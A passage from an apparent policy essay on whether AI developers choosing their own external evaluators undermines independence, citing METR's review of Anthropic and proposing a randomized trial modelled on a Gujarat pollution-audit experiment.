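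The funding conditions would not prevent a repeat of what happened in Gujarat. The signatories would ban payments that depend on an evaluator's findings, but a developer can reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again. They also ask for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but not for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator. They don't say whether declining to invite an evaluator back would count as retaliation, and a company could always say that it wanted a fresh view.

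Current practice falls short of some conditions. Evaluators at OpenAI cannot talk freely to staff. Anthropic is working with the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, though the two companies announced a major business partnership in December 2025. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate, and Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic. But the Forum's signatories are stricter and would rule out evaluators that do other significant business with the company.

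The redactions in METR's report are a harder case because the signatories would let a company protect critical interests in intellectual property and public safety, and Anthropic could argue that information that could speed up its competitors falls under both. The time limit might help more, because Anthropic would eventually have to release the evidence, though perhaps long after anyone could use it to oppose a launch.

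The signatories say that their list is incomplete and that embedded evaluation should add to other oversight. Two more conditions would directly address whether evaluators can say no. One would require evaluators to give the board a recommendation before each major launch. The other would require the company to appoint them for a fixed term of several years, which it could not cut short. Evaluators would still have to worry about the end of their term unless another body chose their successors.

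### A Gujarat trial for AI

Researchers could test the effect of letting developers choose their evaluators by repeating the Gujarat experiment with AI launches. For each launch, a lottery would decide whether the developer picked the evaluator or an independent body assigned one. If evaluators picked by developers opposed 10% of launches and assigned evaluators opposed 30%, researchers would need about 60 launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The leading companies would take years to launch that many systems.

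A faster test would give two teams the same confidential evidence about each model. The developer would choose one team, and the other would have no prospect of future work with the developer. Companies could start with reviews like the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, which needed only one internal report. Repeating METR's study at Anthropic would take about 27 weeks of one person's time, not counting the time of staff who answered questions.

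If the two teams usually agreed, there would be less reason to worry about developers choosing their own evaluators. If the independent team objected far more often, that would support having someone else choose them, but it would not prove that the team's objections were right. In Gujarat, technicians could settle such disagreements by measuring the chimney's emissions again. For AI, a third team would have to examine the evidence without knowing who wrote each verdict, and researchers would have to follow the models after release to see which warnings came true.
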